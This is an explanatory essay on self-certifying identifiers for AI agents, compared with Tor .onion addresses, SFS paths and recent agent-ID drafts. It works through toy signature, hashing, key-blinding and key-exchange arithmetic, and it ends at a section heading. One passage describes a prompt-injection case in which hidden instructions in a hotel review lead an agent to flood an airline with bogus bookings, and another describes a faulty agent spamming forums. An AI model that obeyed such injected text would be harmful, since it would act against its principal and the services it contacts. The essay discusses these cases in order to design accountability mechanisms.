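# Public-key identifiers for AI agents on the model of .onion addresses

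## Agents, operators and cryptographic keys

An AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that carries out tasks such as making phone calls or buying goods online with little human direction. An agent identifier is a string of characters that distinguishes one agent from others, as a tail number does for aircraft. During 2026 several governments and standards bodies began considering how agents should get identifiers and who should issue them. A public-key identifier needs no issuer, because a program computes it from a cryptographic key and anyone can check that the two match. Tor, a network that hides the location of servers and their visitors, already names its hidden services this way, with addresses that end in .onion.

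*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from other software in two ways. Unlike a chatbot, which only talks to its user, an agent acts directly on outside systems such as a flight-booking website. It can also work from a request that leaves many details unspecified, whereas conventional software needs exact instructions.

### Who sent the booking request?

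Suppose Maria asks a travel-booking agent, run by a company called Tern Travel, to get her to Rome for a weekend in May for under €300. The agent searches fares, picks a flight and sends a booking request to an airline. If the airline wants to know who sent the request, there are at least five reasonable answers.

The model is the trained network that produces the text and the decisions. Tern licenses it from an AI laboratory, and thousands of other businesses use the same one. The deployment is the model together with Tern's standing instructions, access to fare databases and a payment tool, and a spending limit. All of Tern's customers share it. An agent instance is one running copy with its own history and state. Maria's instance holds her passport details and everything it has read that afternoon. Tern is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and has to answer for it. Maria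 is the principal, the person the agent acts for. If she ran the software on her own laptop, she would be both operator and principal.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for an organisation that runs AI systems for users, which is close to "operator". The paper leaves aside chains in which one company runs a system for another company, which modifies it and serves it to the public. Tern may well be part of such a chain, if the laboratory hosts the model, but it still counts as the operator here because the airline and Maria would both turn to Tern if something went wrong.

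*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model and the configured agent from the "workload", a particular process on a particular machine. An agent instance differs slightly from a workload because its history, not the machine it runs on, makes it the same instance over time. Maria's instance could stop tonight and resume tomorrow on a different server with its memory intact, and one piece of hardware can handle calls for several instances in a single batch.

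The distinction between instance and deployment matters because two instances of one deployment can behave very differently. Suppose Maria's instance of Tern reads a hotel review in which somebody has hidden instructions (an attack called prompt injection) and starts flooding the airline with bogus bookings, while Tern's other instances work normally. If the airline can identify only the deployment, it has to block all of Tern's instances or none.

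### Keys, signatures and hashes

A key pair consists of a private key, which makes signatures, and a matching public key, which checks them. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks.

In a toy version of RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, the agent's public key could be the two numbers 33 and 3, and its private key the number 7. To sign a number, the agent raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder as the signature. To check the signature, the airline raises it to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which should be the number the agent signed.

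Messages are usually longer than one number, so the agent first shrinks the message with a hash function, which turns any input into a short value of fixed size. A crude hash function adds up the positions of the letters in the alphabet and keeps the remainder after division by 33. For the message ROME, the sum is 18 + 15 + 13 + 5 = 51, so the hash is 18. The agent signs 18 and gets 6. The airline receives "ROME, signature 6" and calculates the hash of ROME, which is 18. It then cubes the signature to get 216, which also leaves a remainder of 18 after division by 33, so the signature matches the message. If someone had changed ROME to OSLO on the way, the hash would have been 28, and the airline would have rejected the message.

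The toy example is insecure in two ways. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long that nobody can factor in practice. Newer schemes use different arithmetic and shorter keys. The toy hash is worse, because MORE has the same letters as ROME and therefore the same hash, so a signature on one is also valid for the other. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which no known method can find two inputs with the same hash. This allows a short hash to stand in for a long message or a public key.

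An eavesdropper can still copy "ROME, signature 6" and send it again tomorrow. To prevent this, the airline picks a new random number, called a challenge, and asks the agent to sign it. If the challenge is 5, the correct signature is 14, so the copied 6 won't work. A signature on a new challenge is a proof of possession, which shows that whoever is answering controls the private key, but not what program is answering or who owns it.

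*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes developers giving agents long-lived API keys and bearer tokens, which work for any person or program that obtains them. Developers often leave these credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

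People often use the terms identifier, name, attribute and credential loosely. An identifier is a unique string that refers to one thing. A readable name, such as "Tern Travel Assistant", is easy to remember, but it need not be unique and any impostor can type it. An attribute is a piece of information about the thing, for instance that Tern's agent passed a safety audit or that two hotels have complained about it. A credential is evidence that its holder presents to gain acceptance, such as a token showing that Maria has authorised one flight up to €300. An identifier alone is not evidence of anything. Chan and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, give the example of ORCID, which assigns each researcher a number, but there is no reliable way to verify that the person quoting a number is the researcher it refers to.

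### What the identifiers are for

Agent identity came up repeatedly at IETF 127, a San Francisco meeting of the body that writes the internet's technical standards. After attending, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents at all, and what identification means for the people they act for. The literature gives at least three purposes, which have quite different requirements.

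The most basic task is recognising the same agent at another service, which existing mechanisms do badly. An API token usually identifies a user or a device to a single service, so the airline and a hotel chain cannot tell that they are dealing with the same instance. User accounts separate Maria's activity from her neighbour's but do not distinguish between her agents.

Identifiers would also help people report and stop a faulty agent. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a recommendation agent that malfunctions and, without its user noticing, begins spamming discussion forums and sending malformed requests to web services. Each service could revoke the agent's token or block its network address, but the agent would carry on at the next service. With a common identifier, the services can all report the same instance to its deployer, who investigates and shuts it down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge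 that the deployer may not respond.

The most demanding purpose is tracing harm to a responsible person. In another case from the same paper, someone sets up an agent to run telephone scams, and it creates sub-agents, possibly with several different deployers, to place the calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID alongside the call. Each ID links back to the agent that created the sub-agent, and investigators follow the links to the user. Police could often find the user through network address records as well, so the paper conservatively estimates that IDs would only save time here. This weakens the case for identifiers as a tracing tool, at least where good logs already exist.

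In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues compare the link between an agent and a legal person to a car's licence plate. They stress that the link need not be public. An authority could hold the name and release it only for legal action, or the agent could reveal only that some real person is responsible for it.

Recognizing an agent requires only an identifier that stays the same and that nobody else can use. An airline, for example, can record an agent's good and bad conduct under that identifier without knowing who is behind it. Stopping an agent also requires someone who can switch it off and a way to reach them. Tracing an agent requires identifying a person or company that a court can act against. A scheme can therefore be excellent for recognition but useless for tracing, and .onion addresses are close to that extreme by design.

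### Official interest in 2026

In February 2026 NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a project on agent identity. NIST asked the public whether the information that makes up an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. It also asked how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and how they can tie an agent's actions back to a human who authorised them. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Two industry coalitions argued in their comments that when an agent fails, organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility, with a clear line between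 what the human intended and what the agent did (summarised in Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*).

By August NIST had firmer views. In its post on the comments, it argued that agents need their own unique identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them, because when an agent uses its user's password, nobody can tell which of the two acted.

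The US intelligence community has a similar worry about its own networks. Its chief information officer, Douglas Cossa, told a conference on 10 August that agents need broad access to work independently, which conflicts with the principle of giving every user as little access as possible. He said the only way to reconcile the two is to start with a common identity system. The government does not have one across its agencies. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) described the requirement as a digital birth certificate for people, devices and agents, and reported that pilots would begin in the autumn.

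Most of this effort concerns agents inside an organisation that already controls them. Booth and colleagues explicitly leave out, for now, external agents from untrusted sources, which is what the airline faces when Maria's agent contacts it. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, covers this case and recommends that a service check the operator's digital signature before doing anything else. This is sensible, but a signature from Tern shows only that Tern sent the request, not which of its instances did. Loosemore also warns that some agents will work through the customer's ordinary browser session and may be indistinguishable from the customer. Identifiers can't help a service recognise these agents if they don't present one.

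### An identifier plus attributes, and three threats

The design in *IDs for AI Systems* predates all of these calls. Each ID contains an identifier, which refers to one instance of a system, and includes or links to a set of attributes. The deployer assigns the identifier in two parts, one shared by every instance of the system and one unique to the instance. Tern might issue "tern-travel-4:88213" to Maria's agent. The suggested attributes are a system card (a document describing the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. Different parties could see different attributes, so a regulator might see the user's identity while the airline might not.

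For the airline to rely on an ID, it must be the same ID that its author created, the claimed author must be the real one, and the ID must belong to the instance that is presenting it. Each condition can fail, which gives three threats:

- Tampering: an attacker alters the ID on its way to the airline, say by deleting a link to past incidents.
- ID spoofing: an attacker writes an ID of their own and passes it off as Tern's.
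- Instance spoofing: an attacker takes the genuine ID of Maria's agent and attaches it to a different agent.

Known techniques deal with the first two fairly well. The encryption that already protects web traffic guards against tampering in transit, and the airline can detect a forged ID by checking Tern's signature, provided it knows Tern's public key. Instance spoofing is harder to prevent because the stolen ID is genuine and its signature is valid. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID cryptographically to the instance's outputs. Another approach is to put a public key in the ID and have the agent answer a fresh challenge using the matching private key, so that a copied ID is useless without that key.

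Even when all three tests pass, the airline still has to trust the ID's author, who may have made a mistake. The 2024 paper notes that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card. The paper recommends only limited experiments, concentrated on activities such as large payments and contacting people. Under its proposal, agents without IDs could still use services.

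### Assigned or computed

In this design the deployer issues the identifier. Other schemes have a state issue it or work under a national standard. China's first national standard for connecting agents provides for what Cao (2026) describes as digital ID cards in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. Estonia plans to give agents personal ID numbers so that people need not hand a bot their entire digital identity, according to *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026). *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that the plan grants no legal personhood and extends to agents the systems that Estonians already use to delegate authority. Some headlines had taken the plan to mean legal rights for software.

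An authority that assigns identifiers can keep them unique, refuse applicants, withdraw an identifier after misconduct, and record who is responsible. But everyone who relies on the identifier has to trust the authority, and every agent needs an authority willing to serve it. *IDs for AI Systems* does not settle who would issue identifiers for agents that people run themselves, without a deployer. If services began to require IDs, those people would have to find another source or be locked out. The paper tentatively suggests an automated issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites their security certificates.

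A self-certifying identifier needs no issuer. Maria's laptop generates a key pair and computes an identifier from the public key, for example by hashing it. The airline receives the public key and repeats the computation to check that the result matches the identifier, then sends a challenge to confirm that the agent controls the private key. But nobody has vouched for Maria, and nothing stops her laptop from quickly generating a thousand more identifiers.

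An .onion address is computed from a key and lets visitors recognise a hidden service. Can similar identifiers let services recognise and track AI agents, even though agents are much easier to copy, alter and restart under a new key than hidden services are? The .onion scheme also keeps the operator hidden, whereas most proposals for governing agents call for identifying the operator. If the operator can be identified, what is lost when the individual agent cannot be?

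## How a .onion address is made and checked

### File names that contained a key

The idea of computing a name from a key is older than Tor. *Escaping the evils of centralized control with self-certifying pathnames* (Mazières and Kaashoek, 1998) applied it to files shared over a network. *Separating key management from file system security* (Mazières, Kaminsky and colleagues, 1999) presented a working version called the Self-certifying File System, or SFS.

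A computer that opens a file on a distant server needs the server's public key, or an attacker on the network can pose as the server. Most secure file systems of the time had one built-in way of supplying keys, usually through a central administrator or certificate companies. Mazières and colleagues argued that no single arrangement could suit everyone from military networks to students running file servers in their dorm rooms, so they put the key in the file name.

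Every SFS path begins with `/sfs/Location:HostID`. The Location is the server's domain name or network address. The HostID is a SHA-1 hash of the server's public key and its Location, written as 32 letters and digits. When somebody opens a file on that path, the client program contacts the server at the Location and checks that its public key matches the HostID. The server must also prove that it holds the private key. The airline makes the same two checks on Maria's self-certifying identifier.

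Anyone with a domain name or network address could generate a key, run the software and have a server that any SFS client could reach. They did not have to register the server with anyone. Users could get the right path however they liked. A colleague might send it, or a certification company might publish a list of readable aliases that pointed to self-certifying paths.

Because the Location went into the hash, a server that moved to a new domain name got a new HostID even if it kept its key. A .onion address contains no location, so a service can keep its address when it moves to another machine.

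### Two kinds of .onion address

Tor is a network of volunteer-run servers called relays, which pass encrypted traffic along a chain so that no single relay sees both ends. *Tor* (Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, 2004) described the network's second-generation design, including a plan for hidden services, which are websites or other servers that people can reach only through Tor. Each service's name encoded a hash of its public key.

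Tor has since used two main formats. Goulet (2021), in *address-spec*, sets them side by side and marks version 2 as deprecated. To make a version 2 address, a service went through these steps:

1. Generate a 1024-bit RSA key pair.
2. Compute the SHA-1 hash of the public key, which is 160 bits long.
3. Keep the first 80 bits and discard the rest.
4. Write the 80 bits in base32 and add ".onion".

Base32 represents binary data with 32 symbols, the letters a to z and the digits 2 to 7. Each symbol stands for 5 bits, so 80 bits take 16 characters. Facebook got its version 2 address, facebookcorewwwi.onion, by generating keys in bulk and keeping one whose hash happened to read well.

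The Tor Project's *Encoding onion addresses* gives the current formula, version 3. With a bar for joining pieces end to end, it amounts to:

```
address  = base32(key | checksum | version) + ".onion"
checksum = first 2 bytes of SHA3-256(".onion checksum" | key | version)
```

The key here is a public key for ed25519, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves, and it takes up 32 bytes. The checksum adds 2 bytes and the version number 1, which makes 35 bytes, or 280 bits, or 56 base32 characters. One of the Tor Project's examples is:

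```
pg6mmjiyjmcrsslvykfwnntlaru7p5svn6y2ymmju6nubxndf4pscryd.onion
```

The first 51 characters and the first bit of the 52nd encode the key. The next 16 bits are the checksum, and the last 8 are the version number. Every version 3 address ends in "d" because the last five bits of its version number are 00011, which is encoded as "d".

A version 3 .onion address contains the service's public key itself, and the only hash in it is the two-byte checksum. People often describe a .onion address as a hash of the service's key, but that is true only of version 2, which has been retired.

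Ed25519 keys are short enough to write out in full in a .onion address. A 1024-bit RSA key would need 205 base32 characters, and each part of a domain name can have at most 63.

The developers settled the remaining details on a mailing list. Kadianakis (2017), in *Proposal for the encoding of prop224 onion addresses*, asked whether to switch to base58, the more compact encoding that Bitcoin uses. Others objected that base58 distinguishes capital from lowercase letters and domain names do not. His first draft also put the version number at the front, so every address would start with "t" for Tor. The version number was moved to the end after one developer replied that people compare the start of an address, then the end, and tend to skip the middle, so a shared beginning would make addresses harder to tell apart.

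### How hard it is to take over an address

To take over a version 2 address, an attacker needs a second key pair whose hash begins with the same 80 bits. Smith (2014), in *onion proposal*, pointed out that a service had exclusive control of its name only if nobody could find such a pair. Each new key has a 1 in 2^80 chance of matching, so the attacker should expect to try about 1.2 × 10^24 keys. At a trillion keys a second, this would take about 38,000 years.

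Matching any existing address takes less work than matching a particular one. Hollebeek (2015), in *Ballot 144 -.onion domains*, calculated that the work falls in proportion to the number of services. With 100,000 services, the same trillion keys a second would match one of them in about 140 days. Hollebeek did not consider this a practical attack at the time, but he urged Tor to fix the weakness before it became one. *Scallion/cathugger attack on Tor*, by the Tor developer yawning, describes the work of matching a full version 2 address as large but not totally unfeasible.

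Generating two keys that share an address takes far fewer tries than matching an address somebody else already uses, a distinction teor drew in *onion name collision*. It takes about 2^40 tries, or roughly a second at the same rate, because any matching pair among the trillion keys will do. Hollebeek thought such a pair useless for an attack, since the attacker made both keys and could have used just one. It would be more of a problem in a scheme meant to hold agents to their record, because an owner with two keys under one identifier could disown what one of them had signed.

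In version 3, an attacker has to find the private key that belongs to one particular public key, because there is no shortened hash to match. *EdDSA* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) puts ed25519 at about the 128-bit security level, or around 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) operations. That is 280 trillion times the effort for version 2. The mailing-list thread *Probability of Guessing a v3 Onion Address* gives 256 bits, but this is the length of the key and measures the difficulty of finding an address by blind guessing. The best known attacks on the key need far fewer steps, close to the square root of the number of possible keys. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break ed25519.

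The checksum is meant to catch typing errors. It has 65,536 possible values, so a random error has a 1 in 65,536 chance of going undetected. After about 45,400 such errors, there would be an even chance of having missed at least one. Kadianakis first put this figure at 256. Ian Goldberg, a cryptographer, replied that this came from the formula for two addresses sharing a checksum, and gave 32,768 instead. Either way, the developers agreed that two bytes were plenty. An undetected error usually does no harm, because the mistyped address contains a key that no service uses and the connection fails. The checksum does not protect against a deliberate attacker, who can calculate a valid one for any key.

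### From the address to a connection

The Tor Project's *Protocol overview* describes how a hidden service, such as a newspaper's tip line, prepares for visitors. The service first picks several relays as introduction points, which will pass on visitors' requests. It reaches each one through a circuit, a chain of relays that can see only their immediate neighbours, so the introduction points don't find out where the service is. The service then writes a descriptor, a signed document that lists the introduction points and the keys for contacting them, and uploads copies to relays that act as directories.

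When a reader types the address into her Tor client, the client first checks the address, including the checksum. It also checks that the key hasn't been altered slightly in a way that ed25519 allows, which would give the same service a different address. The Tor Project's *Deriving blinded keys and subcredentials* explains that without this test, a tool that blocks addresses might block one and miss its equivalents. A blocklist of misbehaving agents would need the same test if it used ed25519 keys.

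The client now has to find the service's descriptor. If it requested the descriptor by address, whoever ran the directory would learn the address, which was a weakness of version 2. *Proving Security of Tor's Hidden Service Identity Blinding Protocol* (Hopper, 2013) cites research in which a relay that held a service's descriptor could learn the service's identity key and launch further attacks to locate the service.

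Version 3 therefore files each descriptor under a temporary key, the blinded key, which by default changes every day. The service and the client each hash the service's public key together with the number of the current period to get a number called the blinding factor. The service multiplies its private key by this factor and the client multiplies the public key by it, which produces a matching key pair.

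A toy version uses powers of small numbers. The public key is the remainder when 2 raised to the power of the private key is divided by 23. If the tip line's private key is 3, its public key is 8. If today's blinding factor is 5, the service multiplies 3 by 5 to get today's private key, 15, and the matching public key is the remainder of 2^15, which is 16. The client doesn't have the private key, but it can raise the public key, 8, to the 5th power, and the remainder is again 16. If tomorrow's factor is 6, both will get 13 as the public key.

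Tor does the same with points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point by a number takes the place of raising to a power. In the notation of the Tor Project's *Appendix A*, B is a fixed point that everyone uses, a is the private key, A is the public key and ℓ is a large prime number:

```
A  = aB
h  = SHA3-256(A, period number, some fixed values)
a' = ha mod ℓ         (today's private key)
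A' = hA = (ha)B       (today's public key)
```

In the toy example, a directory receives 16 today and 13 tomorrow. With numbers of realistic size, it can't link them to 8. Anyone who has the 8 can calculate each day's number and follow the service from day to day. The client needs the whole public key for this calculation before it contacts anyone, so a version 3 address could not be just a hash of the key. In version 2, the client received the key later, inside the descriptor.

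Hopper proved two security properties of the scheme, assuming the hash functions behave like ideal random functions. Without the address, someone who has seen many descriptors can do barely better than guess whether a new one belongs to the same service. Forging a descriptor requires the ability to forge ed25519 signatures, even for someone who has the address. The guarantee against forgery weakens slightly the longer the scheme runs, losing 16 bits over 65,536 daily periods, or about 179 years. This loss comes from the method of proof, not from a known attack.

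The blinded key also determines where the descriptor is stored. Tor arranges the directories in a ring, in an order that depends on their keys and on a random value that changes every period. Hashing the blinded key gives two positions on the ring. By default, the service uploads the descriptor to the four directories after each position, and the client picks one of the first three at random. Nobody can predict the random value far in advance, so a censor will struggle to place relays in the right spots. The directories check the signature on each upload, but can't decrypt the contents without the service's public key.

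When the descriptor arrives, the client checks that it contains the blinded key the client computed. The client then verifies the blinded key's signature on a short-lived key and the short-lived key's signature on the descriptor. If both signatures are valid, the client decrypts the list of introduction points.

The client has meanwhile picked another relay at random, the rendezvous point, and built a circuit to it. It uses an introduction point to send the service the rendezvous point's name and the first half of a key exchange. The service builds its own circuit to the rendezvous point and sends back the second half. The Tor Project's *The rendezvous protocol* describes the last check, in which the client works out what a correct reply should contain and compares that with the reply it received. Producing a correct reply requires the private key that matches an encryption key in the descriptor.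 The client's half of the exchange serves as a challenge that is new each time. The exchange also gives both sides secret keys for encrypting the rest of the conversation.

The service's long-term private key is not used in this last exchange, because it serves only to make the blinded keys. The design lets an operator keep it offline and give the server a supply of short-lived keys, so that an intruder could impersonate the service only until these ran out. The first release with version 3 services did not implement this option. An operator using it would have to keep the blinded private keys offline too, because anyone who had one of them and the address could compute the blinding factor and divide it out to recover the long-term key. In the toy example, dividing 15 by 5 gives back the original 3.

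A .onion address identifies the service that receives the connection. The visitor stays anonymous unless the service requires otherwise. With agents, the receiver will often want to identify the caller, as an airline does when Maria's agent calls it.

### Why there is no issuer and no visible location

The client reads the key from the address and does the rest by calculation, without looking up who owns the address. Ordinary domain names need a registry because two companies may both want tern-travel.com, and somebody has to decide which one gets it. Onion addresses don't need a registry because two people who generate ed25519 keys at random will, for all practical purposes, never get the same one.

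*The ".onion" Special-Use Domain Name*, the IETF standard that reserves .onion for Tor, treats a name as the identity of a service. Appelbaum writes there that the names "cannot be registered, assigned, transferred or revoked", and that owning one means only controlling the key pair. A newspaper that sold its tip line could give the buyer the private key, but the buyer could never be sure that the newspaper hadn't kept a copy.

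Tor does have a central group of directory authorities, which votes on the list of relays and generates the random value that orders the ring. If these authorities stopped working, hidden services would eventually become unreachable, but the authorities cannot give a service's address to someone else.

The service's location stays hidden because the address doesn't contain it and the service communicates only through circuits. It uploads to directories anonymously. The introduction points and the rendezvous point each connect directly only to the nearest relay in the service's circuit, and the data that the rendezvous point passes on is encrypted so that it can't be read there. These protections can fail if a deployment is faulty or the protocol itself has flaws, as an earlier draft of the standard, *onion* (Appelbaum, 2015), warns.

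A service can have a .onion address without hiding its location. Tor's single onion services normally connect directly to the rendezvous point, giving up their anonymity for a shorter route. Clients check their addresses the same way they check those of other onion services. An agent could likewise have an identifier computed from its key without using Tor's methods for concealing where it runs.

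### What a successful connection proves

Completing the exchange proves to the reader's client that whoever answered controls the private key behind the address, or at least holds current keys that the private key has authorised. It also gives the client an encrypted channel to that party, which nobody in between can read or alter.

The client has no proof that the newspaper runs the tip line. The reader believes this because she saw the address on the front page. If she had copied an impostor's look-alike address from a forum, it would have passed every check. The connection doesn't show that the same people are in charge as last month, since a thief with a copy of the private key would answer correctly. It also doesn't show that a single machine is behind the address, since the Tor Project describes ways of spreading one service over several. The people running the tip line may also be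 dishonest. They could publish the names of everyone who sends a tip, and their keys would still pass the client's checks.

In the 2015 discussion that Hollebeek took part in, Kirk Hall of the security company Trend Micro complained that there was no central registry of .onion domain owners. Gervase Markham of Mozilla answered that the certificates under discussion would name the owner, which would mean relying on an issuer again.

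## Agent identifiers built from public keys

A hidden service may keep the same address for years, but an agent can start, copy itself and shut down within minutes, on computers that belong to several companies. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that only self-certifying identifiers suit such agents, because platforms that distrust one another have no registrar in common. That claim is too strong, since Tern can assign numbers such as "tern-travel-4:88213" as fast as it starts instances, without anyone else's approval. But Tern can also withdraw a number, and an agent that leaves Tern loses it. People who run agents on their own laptops have no company to issue them numbers. Identifiers built from public keys avoid these problems, and several groups have now built them for agents.

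### From a key to an SID

Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, define a self-certifying identifier, or SID, that closely resembles a version 2 .onion address. Their text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF and that lapses after six months. With P for the public key, the formula is:

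```
SID = Context | CI
CI  = base32(RIPEMD160(SHA256(P)))
```

SHA-256 turns the key into 256 bits, and a second hash function, RIPEMD-160, reduces these to 160. In base32, that is 32 characters. The Context in front indicates the type and size of the key. The sample identifiers use "1" for this, which brings the total to 33 characters:

```
1exq5yqbl6l48pf0fu7juhltjkrbu2rxf
```

In slides with the same title, Duda and colleagues compare the construction to Bitcoin addresses, which use the same two hash functions in the same order.

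An SID keeps 160 bits of the hash, while a version 2 .onion address kept 80. Finding a second key that matches a given SID would take about 2^160 tries, so it would be easier to attack the private key directly, which takes about 2^128 operations for ed25519. Generating any two keys that share an SID takes about 2^80 tries, the same as matching a given version 2 address, so it is impractical for an owner to disown a signature by holding two keys under one SID.

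### How two agents open a connection

Duda and colleagues designed SIDs for agents that delegate work to other agents. Suppose Maria's instance wants a room from a booking agent that a hotel chain in Rome runs. Before the two agents make contact, their operators (which Duda and colleagues call providers) agree on terms. Tern and the hotel chain prove to each other that they hold their keys, open an encrypted channel and negotiate what Maria's instance may do. They write the result into a capability, which is a signed permit:

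```
CAP = [sp, cp, ca, sa, authority, control]
```

The first four fields are the identifiers of the hotel chain, Tern, Maria's instance and the hotel's agent. The authority field lists the allowed actions, spending limits and a time window. The control field states whether the capability can be used once or several times, and contains numbers that help the hotel's agent spot repeats. Both companies sign the capability and encrypt it so that only the hotel's agent can read it. Tern then passes it to Maria's instance.

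The agents next agree on a secret key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In a toy version, both start from the number 2 and keep remainders after division by 23. Maria's instance picks the secret number 3 and sends 2^3, which is 8. The hotel's agent picks 4 and sends 2^4, which is 16. Maria's instance then computes 16^3 and the hotel's agent computes 8^4. Both get 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 2, the shared key. With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper who sees both messages can't work out the key.

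Nothing in this exchange shows who sent which number, so each agent signs its own. With g for the starting number and x and y for the two secrets, the handshake goes as follows:

1. Maria's instance sends its SID, the hotel agent's SID, g^x, a nonce (a random number for one use only) and the encrypted capability. It signs the whole message with its private key.
2. The hotel's agent looks up the public keys of Maria's instance, Tern and the hotel chain. It checks the signature on the message, decrypts the capability, and checks the two companies' signatures and the terms.
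3. The hotel's agent sends back its SID, g^y and a nonce of its own, all signed.
4. Maria's instance looks up the hotel agent's public key and checks the signature.
5. Both compute g^xy, combine it with a hash of the messages so far to get a master key, and derive from that one encryption key for each direction.

A thief who copies the capability can't use it, because it names Maria's instance and the thief can't sign as that instance. This is an improvement on API keys and bearer tokens, which work for anyone who obtains them. The secrets x and y last for one session, so someone who steals a private key next year can't decrypt this year's conversations. The master key depends on every message, so the two agents will derive different keys if an attacker alters one in transit.

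A subtler weakness of the handshake is that an eavesdropper could record message 1 and send it again. The signature would still be valid, because Maria's instance signs only values it chose or already had. The eavesdropper couldn't complete the exchange, because computing the session key requires x. The hotel's g^y serves as a fresh challenge, which Maria's instance answers with its first correctly encrypted message, but that message comes after the five steps. If the hotel's agent made the booking at step 2, a replay could make it book twice, unless it kept a list of the nonces and capabilities it had already seen.

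The two SIDs in message 1 are also unencrypted. Unless the agents connect through some other encrypted channel, anyone watching the network can see which agent is contacting which.

### What a trusted store is needed for

According to Duda and colleagues, the security of an SID "depends on the trustful binding of the SID and the public key". They propose keeping these pairs in a Trustful Mutable Store, a public database that owners can update, and suggest building it on the domain name system or on IPNS, a peer-to-peer naming system.

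If a directory lists a public key for an ordinary identifier, such as agent 88213, anybody who can edit the directory can substitute their own key and pose as the agent. With an SID, Maria's instance sends the hotel's agent both its SID and its public key, which is 32 bytes for ed25519. The hotel's agent hashes the key and checks that the result matches the SID. An attacker's key would hash to a different SID, so the hotel's agent would detect the substitution even if the attacker ran the directory.

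x0x, a peer-to-peer messaging network for AI agents, already works this way. Its code includes a function that hashes a public key and returns an error if the result differs from the identifier. In more recent versions, an x0x user can share a signed card describing an agent, and the software rejects the card unless the key behind the signature hashes to the agent's identifier. The recipient can get the card from anywhere, including a stranger.

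In the five-step handshake as written, the hotel's agent skips this comparison and checks signatures with whatever keys the store returns. A program built that way depends on the store, and Duda and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the right DNS signing keys could publish fraudulent records. Recomputing the hash would remove that danger for any agent still using its original key.

The draft's sample identifiers show how easy this check is to overlook. Two of the four sample SIDs, including the one shown earlier, contain the letter "l", which the draft's version of base32 leaves out because it is hard to distinguish from other characters. No key could produce those two, so a program that recomputed the hash would reject them, but one that only consulted the store would accept them.

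The store is still useful for finding an agent's key from its SID. Another hotel might report a misbehaving agent by its SID alone, and anyone checking the agent's signatures would have to find its key. Tern and the hotel chain also need the hotel agent's key to encrypt the capability before the two agents have exchanged any messages. The source of the key need not be trustworthy in either case, since a false key would not match the hash. Writing out an ed25519 key in full would make this lookup unnecessary, but would take 52 characters instead of 32. Tor made this change in version 3.

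The hotel has to trust somebody for facts that it can't compute from the key, such as whether Tern is responsible for the agent, whether somebody has stolen the key, or whether the agent has a new one. A new key doesn't hash to the old SID, so the hotel has to trust somebody's claim that both belong to the same agent.

The Identity Anchor Protocol's *IAP Protocol Specification v0.1* describes a registry that first signs a certificate stating that an agent's identifier and public key belong together. Anyone can confirm this match with a hash. The certificate's date is more useful because it lets others work out how long the agent has existed. Later, the registry can sign numbered certificates for snapshots of the agent's memory. Anyone relying on the dates or the snapshots has to trust the registry.

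### Comparing the formats

Other designs put the whole key in the identifier. The did:key format, from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C CCG), puts a short code for the key type before the key and encodes both in base58. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) defines a similar format, aip:key. The lengths below include prefixes, and the length for aip:key assumes did:key's encoding, which Prakash's examples appear to use.

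| Format | What the identifier contains | Length in characters | Key algorithm | Can the key be read from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .onion, version 3 | Whole key, checksum and version | 56, plus ".onion" | ed25519 | Yes |
| SID | 160-bit hash (SHA-256, then RIPEMD-160) | 33 in the examples | Not fixed; shown by the prefix | No |
| aip:key | Whole key | 64 | ed25519 | Yes |
| did:key | Whole key and a code for its type | 56 for ed25519, 79 for P-384 | Several | Yes |
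| Identity Anchor Protocol | First 160 bits of a SHA-256 hash | 40 | ed25519 | No |
| x0x | Full 256-bit SHA-256 hash | 64 | ML-DSA-65 | No |

A hotel can check an old signature years later using only the signed message and the identifier if the identifier contains the key. If the identifier is a hash of the key, the hotel must also have kept the key or be able to find it.

Embedding works well only for short keys. ML-DSA-65 is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which ed25519 would not. Its public keys are 1,952 bytes long, according to the documentation of ant-quic, the networking library that x0x uses. In the did:key encoding, such a key would be about 2,700 characters long, so x0x hashes it to 32 bytes instead. A general move to schemes like ML-DSA-65 would therefore push designers back towards using hashes and sending the key separately.

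Each part of a domain name can hold at most 63 characters. An SID fits easily, but an x0x identifier, as usually written, is one character too long.

### From the user to the last sub-agent

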